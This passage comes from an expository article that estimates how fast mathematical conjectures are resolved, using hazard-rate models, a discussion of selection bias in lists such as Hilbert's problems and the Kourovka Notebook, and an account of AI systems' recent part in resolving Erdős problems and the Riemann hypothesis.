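This barely changes the estimate for a 100-year-old conjecture, whose chance of resolution in the next decade is 9.0% with yearly trials and 9.1% in the limit. For a one-year-old conjecture, the chance of resolution in the coming year rises from 33% to 50%. The new version removes the arbitrary unit but raises the rule's already high estimates for young conjectures. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

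### Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different argument. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account of visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's lifetime. If it did, the Wall would stand for another third to three times its present age, which is about two years and eight months to 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later.

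Gott's formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last for at least another Y times its present age. For a conjecture that is 100 years old, the 95% interval for the remaining wait runs from 2.6 years to 3,900 years. An interval that wide is almost sure to contain the true wait, but it is of little use for planning.

Caves objects that Gott's argument can't be a general law. Having already lasted an hour doesn't make an atom with a known half-life any less likely to decay in the next minute. Under Gott's rule, a woman who has just turned 50 would have a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

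*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) explains why Gott's formula may not hold for a single thing whose age is known. In a large collection of things that started at random times and are still going, half are in the first half of their lifetimes, whatever those lifetimes are, so the formula holds for the collection. But a prediction for one thing of known age has to be based on others that have reached that age, and how much longer they last depends on the distribution of lifetimes. If S(x) is the probability of lasting beyond age x, the chance of lasting from age T to age T + t is S(T + t)/S(T), whether or not the thing was observed at a random time.

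Caves concludes that Gott's rule is appropriate only when there is no identifiable time scale. Conjectures have a rough one, since the two rates fitted to famous conjectures imply half-lives of 69 and 117 years. It therefore makes little sense to give a ten-year-old conjecture an even chance of being resolved within the next decade, as Gott's rule would.

The Lindy effect is the broader idea that things that have lasted a long time will probably last longer. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the two strictest of its several definitions contradict each other. If the mean further lifetime always equals the present age, the chance of surviving to a given age is inversely proportional to the square of that age. If the median further lifetime always equals the present age, as in Gott's rule, the chance is inversely proportional to the age itself, and the mean is infinite. The looser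 definition, that the expected further lifetime grows with age, fits any population with a falling hazard rate.

Ord shows that the Lindy effect doesn't require things to get tougher as they age, though people often take it to mean that they do. If the hazard rate is constant but unknown, each year that passes is evidence that it is low, so the forecast should lengthen. Another century without a proof should therefore change mathematicians' estimate of a conjecture's difficulty, even though the conjecture hasn't become more difficult.

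Ord also finds limits to the effect. It eventually fades if hazard rates have a minimum above zero. In the example of easy and hard conjectures, it is nearly over after 100 years, because almost every conjecture left has the same rate of 0.002. The effect also disappears if each hazard rate grows exponentially over time, as it would with steady growth in research effort.

### Calendar time and effort time

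Researchers solve problems by working on them, and the amount of work done in a year can change a great deal. Take one unit of effort to be a year's work on a conjecture at the level when it was posed, and suppose that effort grows at a rate g. In year t the yearly effort is exp(gt), and the total effort so far is

E(t) = (exp(gt) − 1)/g

If effort grows as exp(gt) and each unit of effort has the same chance λ of success, the hazard rate per calendar year is λ exp(gt). The survival function is S(t) = exp(−λE(t)), where E(t) is the total effort up to time t. With λ = 0.01 and g = 0.02, the hazard rate rises from 0.01 to 0.027 after 50 years and 0.074 after 100. The half-life is then 43 years, and 4% of the conjectures remain open after a century. If effort stays level, the half-life is 69 years and 37% remain open.

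For a typical conjecture, g may not be close to 0.02. Hisano and Sornette think the number of mathematicians probably grew faster than world population. But the number of new conjectures on their list also grew, by about 2% a year, so the additional mathematicians were spread over more problems. In their simulation, more mathematicians pose more conjectures, but each conjecture takes as long to resolve as it would if the number of mathematicians were constant.

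One of Hisano and Sornette's own fits suggests that the hazard rate rose by something like 1.5% a year. The yearly number of solutions on their list grew by about 3.5% a year, while the yearly number of new conjectures grew by 2%. If the hazard rate had been constant, the two should have grown at about the same pace. This is weak evidence, because the list has only 60 solved conjectures and may favour recent successes. Hisano and Sornette also say that detecting a rise in productivity would first require a more realistic model of how conjectures arise.

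Effort on a single problem changes much less smoothly than any growth rate suggests. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how activity grew on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems, where many of the people who became active in the autumn of 2025 were not quite professional mathematicians. One of them, Wouter van Doorn, works for a customer-service company and had taken six months' leave in 2024 to do mathematics. If hardly anyone looks at a problem for 40 years and then dozens of people try it in one winter, very little effort time has passed before that winter.

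The odds of success can fall even as effort rises. Vaupel and Yashin describe the search for oil, where over a century it took more and more drilling to find the same amount. Geologists may have been getting better, but the biggest and easiest fields were found first, which could outweigh their growing skill.

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt measures a problem's difficulty by the total effort needed to solve it, counted from when work on it began. One of the examples is the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort needed, each doubling of total effort should have about the same prior chance of solving the problem.

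Suppose the threshold for some problem lies between 100 and a million person-years, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If 10,000 person-years have gone by without success, the chance that the next 10,000 will be enough is log 2/log 100, or 15%. If those also fail, the chance for the following 10,000 is about 10%.

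Cotton-Barratt gives a simpler formula for the case where the uncertainty has no upper limit. After z units of effort without success, the chance of success from one more unit is α/z, where α is a constant that reflects how hard such problems tend to be. If effort grows exponentially at rate g per year, then after a long time the yearly effort is about g times the total so far, or gz units. The chance of success per calendar year (the hazard rate) is then about gz × α/z = αg, which is constant because the growth in yearly effort offsets the falling chance of success per unit.

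The gamma model can produce an exact cancellation. Let the hazard rates per unit of effort follow a gamma distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 50, and let effort grow at g = 0.02. Putting total effort E(t) in place of t in the survival function gives

S(t) = (50/(50 + 50(exp(0.02t) − 1)))^0.5 = exp(−0.01t)

This is the exponential curve that Hisano and Sornette fitted, with a rate of 0.01. Yet the conjectures behind it vary widely in difficulty, with a standard deviation in their rates of 1.4 times the mean. Over a century, the average chance of success per unit of effort among the remaining conjectures falls by a factor of 7.4, while yearly effort grows by the same factor. These changes cancel exactly only because b equals 1/g. Otherwise, the hazard rate starts higher or lower but still settles at a × g.

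So an exponential survival curve doesn't prove that age is irrelevant. In this example, conjectures that have survived for a century have a hazard rate of 0.01. A new batch posed today with the same original mix of difficulty would start at 0.074, because it would get today's level of effort and still include its easy problems. The difference could be smaller or vanish if mathematicians now pose harder conjectures than they did a century ago, which can't be determined from the old batch's survival curve.

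The distinction also matters when the growth of effort changes. If effort stopped growing today, mathematicians would resolve 29% of the surviving conjectures over the next 50 years, while the exponential curve gives 39%. If effort jumped tenfold and stayed there, they would resolve 42% in the first decade. Multiplying the hazard rate by ten would give 63%, which is too high because it ignores how quickly the extra work would use up the easier problems.

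### Breakthroughs that resolve several conjectures

All of these models assume that each conjecture is resolved independently of the others, but one idea can resolve several at once. In 1959 Richard Kadison and Isadore Singer posed a question that arose from quantum mechanics. Over the following decades mathematicians showed that it was equivalent to several conjectures in other fields, so when Adam Marcus, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava answered it in 2013, they resolved all of them. Perelman's work on the Poincaré conjecture also proved William Thurston's much broader geometrization conjecture, which was posed 78 years after Poincaré's.

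Suppose each breakthrough resolves two conjectures on a list, but the average number of resolutions per year stays the same. With 100 open conjectures and a hazard rate of 0.01 per year, the chance of a year with no resolutions is 37% if conjectures are resolved independently and 61% if they are resolved in pairs. A year with unusually few or many resolutions is then weaker evidence that the rate has changed.

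Clustering also makes the fitted rates less certain. The 95% range of 0.007 to 0.014 for Hisano and Sornette's rate is valid only if their 42 resolutions were independent. If they came from 21 breakthroughs that resolved two conjectures each, the range would widen slightly, to about 0.0065 to 0.015. Uneven clusters would widen it more. If nine breakthroughs in ten resolved one conjecture and the tenth resolved eleven, the average would still be two, but the range would be roughly 0.005 to 0.022. That would include the rate of 0.0059 from Bergal's fit, so the two studies might not disagree. These cluster sizes are invented, and the real ones could be smaller.

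A breakthrough can also raise a problem's hazard rate without resolving it. Physics World cites Fermat's Last Theorem as a problem that required new mathematical tools. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from the conjecture about elliptic curves that grew out of Taniyama's questions, and Wiles began working on that conjecture. The theorem was then about 349 years old, so Laplace's rule would have given it a 2% chance of being proved within eight years, which is how long it took. This is only one case, picked with hindsight, but a mathematician who knew about Ribet's result had much better evidence than the theorem's age.

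A new method can raise the chance that an open problem is resolved in a given year for many problems at once, even logically unrelated ones. Scientific American reports that language models helped with a series of Erdős problems within a few months, mostly by finding relevant results in the literature and sometimes by combining known theorems into new solutions. Because these resolutions share a cause, treating them as independent events with a fixed yearly probability would greatly overstate how much evidence they provide about the rate in other years.

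## How does the choice of conjectures distort the answer?

The two published rates, 0.01 and 0.006 a year, both come from conjectures that someone chose to include on Wikipedia. A conjecture's chance of being included depends partly on how long it stayed open and whether anyone has solved it, which is what the studies were trying to measure. Some of the resulting biases make the estimated rates too low, and others make them too high.

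### Which conjectures people remember

Lists of known conjectures tend to leave out questions that were answered quickly, which makes the typical wait look too long. If a mathematician asks a question in June and a colleague answers it in August, the answer will probably appear as a theorem in a paper, and no encyclopedia will list the question as a conjecture. If every conjecture had a 1% chance of being resolved each year, but only those that stayed open for 20 years became known, the known ones would take 120 years on average, compared with 100 for all conjectures.

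A researcher who knows when each conjecture joined the list can correct this error by measuring time from that date. The correction isn't enough if conjectures differ in difficulty. In the earlier example of 500 easy conjectures and 500 hard ones, the average hazard rate was 0.026 at the start and 0.013 after 25 years. Someone who knew only of the conjectures that lasted 25 years would measure the lower rate even after the correction, because their list would be missing the easy conjectures resolved before then.

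Conjectures become famous partly because they are hard. Hisano and Sornette think a conjecture usually has to resist many attempts, or play a distinguished part in mathematics, before it gets into a collection like the one they used. If someone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1700, it might now be a minor result that few people outside number theory know. This bias also makes the measured waits too long.

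Solved conjectures may be easier to remember than open ones, as Bergal suggests for old conjectures in particular. A proof can put a conjecture into the textbooks, while an unsolved question from 1880 that nobody works on any more may survive only in the journal where it first appeared. This has the opposite effect, because a list with too many solved conjectures makes the resolution rate look too high.

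Bergal also expects people to remember very recently solved conjectures better. This would matter even if mathematicians posed conjectures at a steady rate, because each extra solved conjecture on the list raises the number of resolutions relative to the number of open conjectures. Bergal, however, says it matters only because that rate has probably changed.

Finally, recent conjectures have had little time to be resolved, so averaging only the solved ones underestimates how long conjectures take, as in the earlier example of 1,000 conjectures posed 25 years ago.

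### How growth shortens the observed waits

Hisano and Sornette showed that long waits are under-represented among the solved conjectures on a growing list. The calculation below combines their formula with a constant hazard rate. It is new and does not come from either published study.

Let the number of new conjectures per year grow at a rate a, and let r be the number posed this year. Then mathematicians posed r exp(−au) conjectures in the year that lies u years back, and a share exp(−λu) of those are still open. Adding up all past years gives

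conjectures ever posed = r/a

conjectures still open = r/(a + λ)

The share still open is the second number divided by the first, or a/(a + λ). With a = 0.02 and λ = 0.01, that is 67%.

A solved conjecture can show a wait of τ years only if someone posed it at least τ years ago. There are (r/a) exp(−aτ) conjectures that old. The probability density for a wait of exactly τ is λ exp(−λτ), so the number of observed waits near τ is proportional to

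exp(−aτ) × exp(−λτ) = exp(−(a + λ)τ)

This is an exponential curve with a mean of 1/(a + λ), or 33 years, although the true mean is 100 years. If mathematicians posed three conjectures this year, the list would contain 150 conjectures, with 50 solved after an average of 33 years and 100 still open, also with an average age of 33 years.

Including the open conjectures removes this bias. The 150 conjectures have a total exposure of 150 × 33.3 = 5,000 years. Dividing the 50 resolutions by 5,000 years gives the correct rate of 0.01 per year. This calculation doesn't require knowing a.

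The formula also limits the average wait of solved conjectures. However small λ is, 1/(a + λ) can't exceed 1/a, which is 50 years at 2% growth. But the proved conjectures that Kang and colleagues collected took about 55 years on average. A few very long waits raise that average, so the excess may be due to chance in a small sample. Other possible explanations are that slow conjectures are over-represented on their list or that the number of conjectures grew by less than 2% a year.

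### How much the fitted rate depends on the open share

In Hisano and Sornette's trimmed data, 80 of 122 conjectures were open, or 66%. That is very close to the predicted 67%, but it is not independent support for the model, because they chose λ partly to reproduce this ratio. For any share p still open, the earlier calculation of the rate from these counts becomes

λ = a(1 − p)/p

| Share still open | Rate λ at a = 0.02 | Half-life in years |
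|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.020 | 35 |
| 58% (full list, 84 of 144) | 0.014 | 49 |
| 66% (trimmed list, 80 of 122) | 0.0105 | 66 |
| 75% | 0.0067 | 104 |
| 80% | 0.005 | 139 |

Random variation alone would put the open share in a sample of 122 conjectures between about 57% and 74%, which corresponds to values of λ from 0.015 down to 0.007. The estimate of λ is also proportional to a, the annual growth rate of the number of conjectures. If a were 3% instead of 2%, the same 80 open and 42 solved conjectures would give λ = 0.016.

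Selective memory affects the estimate just as directly. If a solved conjecture is twice as likely as an open one to be listed, the ratio of solved to open conjectures doubles, and so does the estimated rate, from 0.01 to 0.02. Dividing resolutions by exposure gives only 0.015, because each extra solved conjecture also adds years of exposure. If open conjectures are twice as likely to be listed, the two methods give 0.005 and 0.006.

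### The missing conjectures on Wikipedia's list

Hisano and Sornette found that the curve for open conjectures lay too high, and concluded that their list lacked many conjectures with intermediate waits. Such a curve always starts at 100%, so if young conjectures are missing, the older ones make up too large a share, which raises the whole curve.

The list's counts give a rough idea of how many recent and quickly solved conjectures are missing. If a + λ = 0.03, about 45% of the open conjectures should be less than 20 years old, and about 45% of the solved ones should have taken less than 20 years. The list has 80 open conjectures older than that, so it should have about 66 younger ones, but it has four. It also has 42 solved conjectures that took 20 years or more, so it should have about 35 that took less, but it has 18.

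About 60 young open conjectures seem to be missing from Wikipedia's list, but only about 17 quickly solved ones. These numbers depend on the fitted rate, which is uncertain, but the difference is big enough to matter. A conjecture made in 2000 and proved in 2008 apparently had a much better chance of being on the list in 2012 than one made in 2000 that was still open. This bias towards solved conjectures explains why the estimated rate fell from 0.014 to about 0.01 when Hisano and Sornette removed everything under 20 years.

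The 20-year threshold probably didn't remove the whole problem. Even above it, both curves fell more slowly than they would at the fitted rate, perhaps because the list also had too few conjectures that took 20 to 50 years, or because the true resolution rate was lower than 0.01.

### Lists that someone fixed in advance

A better way to avoid selection by outcome is to use a list published before the outcomes were known. Every question on the list counts, including those answered within months and those since forgotten. Exposure starts when the list is published, and the rate is again resolutions divided by exposure.

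The table follows four such lists up to August 2026, before the claimed Navier–Stokes solution that September and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. It includes only questions definite enough to have an answer, such as a yes or no, an algorithm or a construction, and deciding which ones qualify takes some judgement. The ranges treat resolutions as independent.

| List | Definite questions | Resolved | Years of exposure | Rate per year | 95% range |
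|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert (1900), disputed answers not counted | 14 | 8 | 1,189 | 0.007 | 0.003–0.013 |
| Hilbert (1900), disputed answers counted | 14 | 12 | 894 | 0.013 | 0.007–0.023 |
| Kourovka Notebook, first issue (1965) | 65 | 55 | 1,165 | 0.047 | 0.036–0.061 |
| Smale (1998) | 17 | 5 | 400 | 0.013 | 0.004–0.029 |
| Millennium Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | 160 | 0.006 | 0.0002–0.035 |

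Of David Hilbert's 23 problems of 1900, several are research programmes, such as axiomatizing physics, and one is a recommendation that mathematicians work more on the calculus of variations. On a fairly strict reading, 14 of the 23 are definite questions. Mathematicians had resolved three of these beyond dispute by 1950 and eight by 2000, with no more resolved by August 2026.

Four more of Hilbert's questions, including the continuum hypothesis and the consistency of arithmetic, have answers that some mathematicians don't think settle what he asked. Counting all four as resolved nearly doubles the rate, from 0.007 to 0.013. As of August 2026, that would leave only two definite questions open: the Riemann hypothesis and a problem about equations in prime numbers that includes the Goldbach and twin prime conjectures.

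A fixed list such as Hilbert's helps because it keeps questions that were resolved quickly, which would normally be forgotten. Hilbert's third problem asked whether any polyhedron can be cut up and reassembled into any other polyhedron of the same volume. Max Dehn showed within a few months, in 1900, that this is not always possible.

Steve Smale listed 18 problems in 1998, after Vladimir Arnold asked several mathematicians to propose problems for the new century. Two are too open-ended to count, including one about the limits of intelligence, and another has two separate parts, which leaves 17 definite questions. Mathematicians resolved two by 2003, a third in 2007 and a fourth in 2016. A fifth, the Jacobian conjecture, was resolved in July 2026 in the form Smale stated. Without it, the resolution rate would be 0.010.

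Trefethen wrote in August 2026 that only one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Problems, the Poincaré conjecture, had been resolved. Perelman proved it about two and a half years after the list was announced, and the other six problems had each been on the list for just over 26 years, for a total of about 160 years across all seven. One resolution in 160 years is a rate of 0.006 a year, almost the same as Bergal's 0.0059. The agreement means very little, because a single resolution is compatible with mean waits from about 30 years to several thousand.

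These lists overlap, so they can't be pooled as if they were separate evidence. Four of Smale's problems are also Millennium Problems, and one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, is on Hilbert's list as well. Pooling the lists would count Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture twice.

The Scottish Book, a notebook that mathematicians kept at the Scottish Café in Lwów (now Lviv), is harder to use. It had 193 problems by May 1941, but some already had solutions and others were probably unsolvable, so fewer than 193 were open, definite questions. Estimating a hazard rate would require the status and date of every entry. At a constant rate of 0.008 per year, about half of a list would be resolved in 85 years. At 0.016, about three-quarters would be.

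In 1936 Stanisław Mazur offered a live goose for a solution to problem 153 in the Scottish Book. Per Enflo solved it 36 years later, in 1972, and Mazur gave him the goose in a ceremony on Polish television. The case is well known, but one memorable success is not enough to estimate a rate.

### The Kourovka Notebook

The Kourovka Notebook is the most informative of these lists, though the least famous. It began in 1965 at a meeting of researchers in group theory, the algebraic study of symmetry. A new issue has appeared every two to four years, adding problems and updating earlier ones, and the 21st came out in 2026. Khukhro and Mazurov (2014), who edit the collection, report in *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* that mathematicians have solved more than three-quarters of the problems in the first two issues.

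Their archive gives references for the solved problems, so a reader can date each solution. For the first issue, it has 60 solved entries and 20 open ones. One problem appears in both groups because only some of its parts have been solved. Fifteen of the 80 entries ask for a description, a classification or a set of conditions, and only five of those are solved. The other 65 are definite questions, and 55 of them have answers.

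| Period | Open at the start | Resolved | Years of exposure | Rate per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1975 | 65 | 37 | 447 | 0.083 | 0.058–0.114 |
| 1976–1995 | 28 | 15 | 378 | 0.040 | 0.022–0.065 |
| 1996–August 2026 | 13 | 3 | 340 | 0.009 | 0.002–0.026 |

The hazard rate fell by about nine-tenths between the first decade and the last three decades. A constant rate equal to the overall average of 0.047 would have produced about 21, 18 and 16 resolutions in the three periods, but the actual numbers were 37, 15 and 3. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Growth in the number of conjectures cannot explain it either, because all of these questions appeared in the same year.

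The mixture of easy and hard conjectures described in the previous section would produce this fall. The fall is also much clearer evidence against a constant hazard rate than the Wikipedia data, where growth and selection obscure the pattern. Part of it may come from fading interest, since group theorists probably worked harder on these questions in 1970 than in 2010. The dates don't show how much each explanation contributes.

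The rate for the last three decades, 0.009, is close to the rates from Wikipedia's conjectures, although it is based on only three resolutions. Famous conjectures seem to be resolved at about the same rate as Kourovka questions that have already been open for 30 years. That makes sense if a conjecture usually has to stay open for decades before it becomes famous.

The Kourovka figures have some weaknesses too. The dates are those of publication, sometimes of an English translation, so many are probably a year or two late. Eleven of the 90 problem numbers in the first issue are missing. Khukhro and Mazurov explain that they occasionally removed a problem at its author's request because it was ill-conceived or no longer topical, for example because of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that made some questions obsolete. Some of the missing problems may therefore have been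 resolved in effect, so leaving them out reintroduces a little selection by outcome.

### What fixed lists still select for

Most of the questions on the famous lists were already old. The Riemann hypothesis was 41 years old when Hilbert included it and 141 when the Clay Institute did. The Poincaré conjecture was 96 when it became a Millennium Problem. Measuring from a list's publication excludes those earlier years, but the questions had still outlasted many easier ones, so their resolution rates are a poor guide to new conjectures.

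The Kourovka Notebook has a milder version of this problem. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (van Doorn, Judin and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about how many different products a set of group elements can have when multiplied in every order. Its author had asked it on the website MathOverflow in March 2013, before it appeared in the Notebook's 2014 issue, so anyone who could answer it quickly had a chance to do so before it was listed. The paper also reports an answer, found with an AI system, to a question from the 1969 issue, so some of the Notebook's questions stay open for decades.

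Sometimes the editors list a question that already has an answer. One of the new problems in the 2026 issue asked whether certain groups are determined by the number of solutions to simple equations in them. Its author told the editors in May that the mathematician John Thompson had already answered it. Counting such cases as quick resolutions inflates the early hazard rate. Solutions to three of the first issue's problems appeared in 1965, the same year as the issue, so someone may already have had them or been close when the list came out. Leaving out those three lowers the first decade's rate only from 0.083 to 0.076.

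The people who make lists also choose problems for their importance and expected difficulty. Smale wanted problems that were simple to state, that he knew personally, and that he thought would matter greatly to the mathematics of the next century. The Clay Institute chose problems that were already famous. Neither list was likely to include a question that a good graduate student could answer in a year. The Kourovka Notebook, however, has many specialist questions that its contributors wanted answered for their own work. This difference in selection probably explains much of the gap between 0.006 and 0.047.

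Trefethen speculates that problems still open after a century may be especially hard because they have few measurable consequences for mathematicians to work with. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP and the Navier–Stokes problem have all lost much of their practical importance since they were posed. Computers have checked more than 12 trillion zeros of Riemann's function, for example, so even a failure of the hypothesis beyond that range would have almost no visible effect on the distribution of primes. If he is right, old problems differ from young ones in kind as well as in age. However, he chose the three examples to make his point and did not compare them with solved problems.

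Being on a list can also speed up a solution. Hilbert's problems directed research for much of the 20th century, and the million-dollar prize may persuade some people to try a Millennium Problem. A question on a famous list may have a higher hazard rate than an equally hard question that few people have heard of. This would offset the bias towards difficult problems, but nobody knows by how much.

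The choice of lists also biases the sample. Many mathematicians have ended a lecture or book with a list of open problems, and most of those lists are forgotten. Hilbert's list is famous partly because work on it was productive. A fairer sample would include the forgotten lists, which might contain more questions that nobody tried to answer and more that turned out to be trivial.

These differences matter most for new, ordinary questions. The first-decade Kourovka rate of 0.083 per year gives a half-life of about eight years, compared with 69 or 117 years from the famous conjectures. Applied to the 1,924 recent conjectures in the OpenConjecture dataset, the Kourovka rate would mean about 150 resolutions in a year, compared with 11 to 19 at the rates for famous conjectures. The Kourovka rate may be too high for this dataset, because many of its conjectures may attract no attention. But the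 estimates are far enough apart that a single year of careful follow-up should show which is closer.

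## Has AI changed how fast open problems are resolved?

Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős problems, which he began in 2023, is the best dated record of how fast people and AI systems resolve open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* compares saved snapshots of the database and counts another 177 such changes between September 2025 and 17 October 2026.

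Dividing these counts by the years of exposure gives a crude hazard rate for each period.

| | January 2024 – August 2025 | September 2025 – 17 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to "solved" | 111 | 177 |
| Length in years | 1.67 | about 1.1 |
| Average number open | about 510 | about 640 |
| Years of exposure | about 850 | about 700 |
| Crude hazard rate per year | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The average of 510 is an estimate, based on a straight line through two counts of open problems. In April 2024 the database had 589 problems, of which 159 were solved and 430 open, according to *You won't remember all my Erdős problems* (escabeche, 2024), a post on the community website MetaFilter. Willems's first snapshot, from September 2025, has 640 open.

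The crude rate therefore roughly doubled. Over the second period, the share of problems resolved rose from 35.5% to 47.2% (576 of 1,221). Both measures overstate how much new mathematics there was.

### What the Erdős counts include

Some of the changes record old proofs. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published work he had missed. That December two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, thought a model had solved problem 333 on its own, until another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

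In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 conjectures marked open. The model found new solutions to four problems and forgotten solutions to nine more. If the same proportion of all 177 changes were new mathematics, there would be only about 54 new results, and the hazard rate would be 0.08. That is probably too low, because fewer old proofs were left to find as the year went on.

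The earlier rate of 0.13 has the same weakness. Erdős died in 1996, so his problems were at least 28 years old by 2024, yet that rate is about 14 times the 0.009 for Kourovka questions that had been open for 30 years. Much of the difference is probably due to Bloom and his readers finding out which problems already had solutions, and they can do that only once per problem.

The list also grew in the second period, when contributors added 230 problems and removed one. Of the additions, 54 already had solutions, so adding them raised the resolved share, which would otherwise have reached about 44.7%. The other 176 were open and nearly offset the 177 that were no longer open, so the number of open problems changed little, from 640 to 645.

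Some entries depend on judgement. Bloom wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) that deciding when a problem counts as solved is partly a matter of taste, for instance when a proof covers all large numbers and leaves a finite computation. Contributors reversed six earlier changes during the second period. The database also counts three problems independent of ZFC as unresolved, although a study of waiting times would count them as resolved.

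Even the genuine part of the increase isn't all due to AI. Bloom added a comment section in August 2025, exactly when the first period ended and the second began, and a community of problem solvers formed around it. Many of them, but not all, used AI. Willems warns that the dates do not show which model, if any, helped with a solution.

### Are the easy problems running out?

If AI systems solve the easy problems first, the counts should surge and then fall. Willems's monthly figures, grouped by quarter, do show a decline.

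| Quarter | Changes to "solved" | Crude hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 52 | 0.32 |
| January–March 2026 | 44 | 0.27 |
| April–June 2026 | 44 | 0.27 |
| July–September 2026 | 31 | 0.19 |

The fall from 52 to 31 could easily be chance, because resolutions come in bursts. The number of changes per month ranges from 3 to 28, and its variance is about six times what it would be if resolutions were independent. One team that runs a model over hundreds of problems can account for much of a month's total.

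Two other changes could hide a shortage of easy problems. The 176 new open problems probably included some easy ones, and the models improved during the year, so a steady count could come from better models solving harder problems. Following only the problems that were open in September 2025 would distinguish the effect of new problems from that of better models, but the monthly totals don't track that group separately.

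The last part of the record is also incomplete. Willems found only one change in the 38 days before 17 October, although OpenAI had published hundreds of results on 6 October, some of them about Erdős problems.

In August 2026 Bloom chose the 68 open Erdős conjectures he considered hardest and most interesting for a test by the research group Epoch AI. Any solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

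Seventeen problems, a quarter of a list of hard ones, were solved in under three months. About four would have been solved in that time at the database's recent rate of 0.25 a year, one or two at the Kourovka rate for new questions, and less than one at the rates for famous conjectures. Bloom fixed the list before anyone knew the outcomes, so fading memory and forgotten proofs can't explain the result. Many of the solutions come from OpenAI's October release, so they are closer to one large event than to 17 independent ones. They are still evidence against the idea that AI was solving only easy problems.

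### The best-known cases

| Problem | Posed | Resolved | Wait in years | Outcome | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 | refuted | nine mathematicians reviewed the proof |
| Cycle double cover | 1970s | July 2026 | about 50 | proved | short written proof |
| Jacobian, three or more variables | 1939 | July 2026 | 87 | refuted | explicit formula that anyone can test |
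| Erdős problem 1 | 1931 | by September 2026 | 95 | refuted | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | 1930s | September 2026 | about 90 | solution claimed | OpenAI's own formal check |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 | proved | Lean and independent checkers |

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows, using algebraic number theory, a field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

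Human mathematicians improved the unit distance result within weeks. Bloom and three others then used related techniques to refute the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. The whole-number version remained open.

The cycle double cover conjecture is that in any network of points joined by lines, a set of loops can cover every line exactly twice, provided that no single line is the only connection between two parts of the network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved it using up to 64 agents in parallel, under instructions to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that the proof needed few new ideas and mostly combined methods that people had tried before.

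Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found the three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that month.

Erdős called problem 1 "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set with N below that fraction of 2ⁿ. Its cheapest successful attempt took 27 hours and cost $405, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

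The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid always have smooth solutions. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute would accept a proof of any one of four statements as an answer, and two of them allow such a force. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Understanding AI reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November.

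### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from one well-understood family, lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a smooth estimate.

Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a partial result about the zeros. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with Claude. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in the Hindustan Times article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had thought he would never live to see the October result, and he called the November one "several orders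 of magnitude more shocking".

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no conventional paper. Lean checks the steps of a proof, but people still have to make sure that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools showed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib. Separate proof-checking programs accepted the proof, and the verifiers found no unproven assumptions in it. Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. For the proof to be wrong, several separately written programs would have to miss the same mistake.

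The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Mathematicians had proved many theorems in number theory by assuming this wider hypothesis, so those theorems now have complete proofs.

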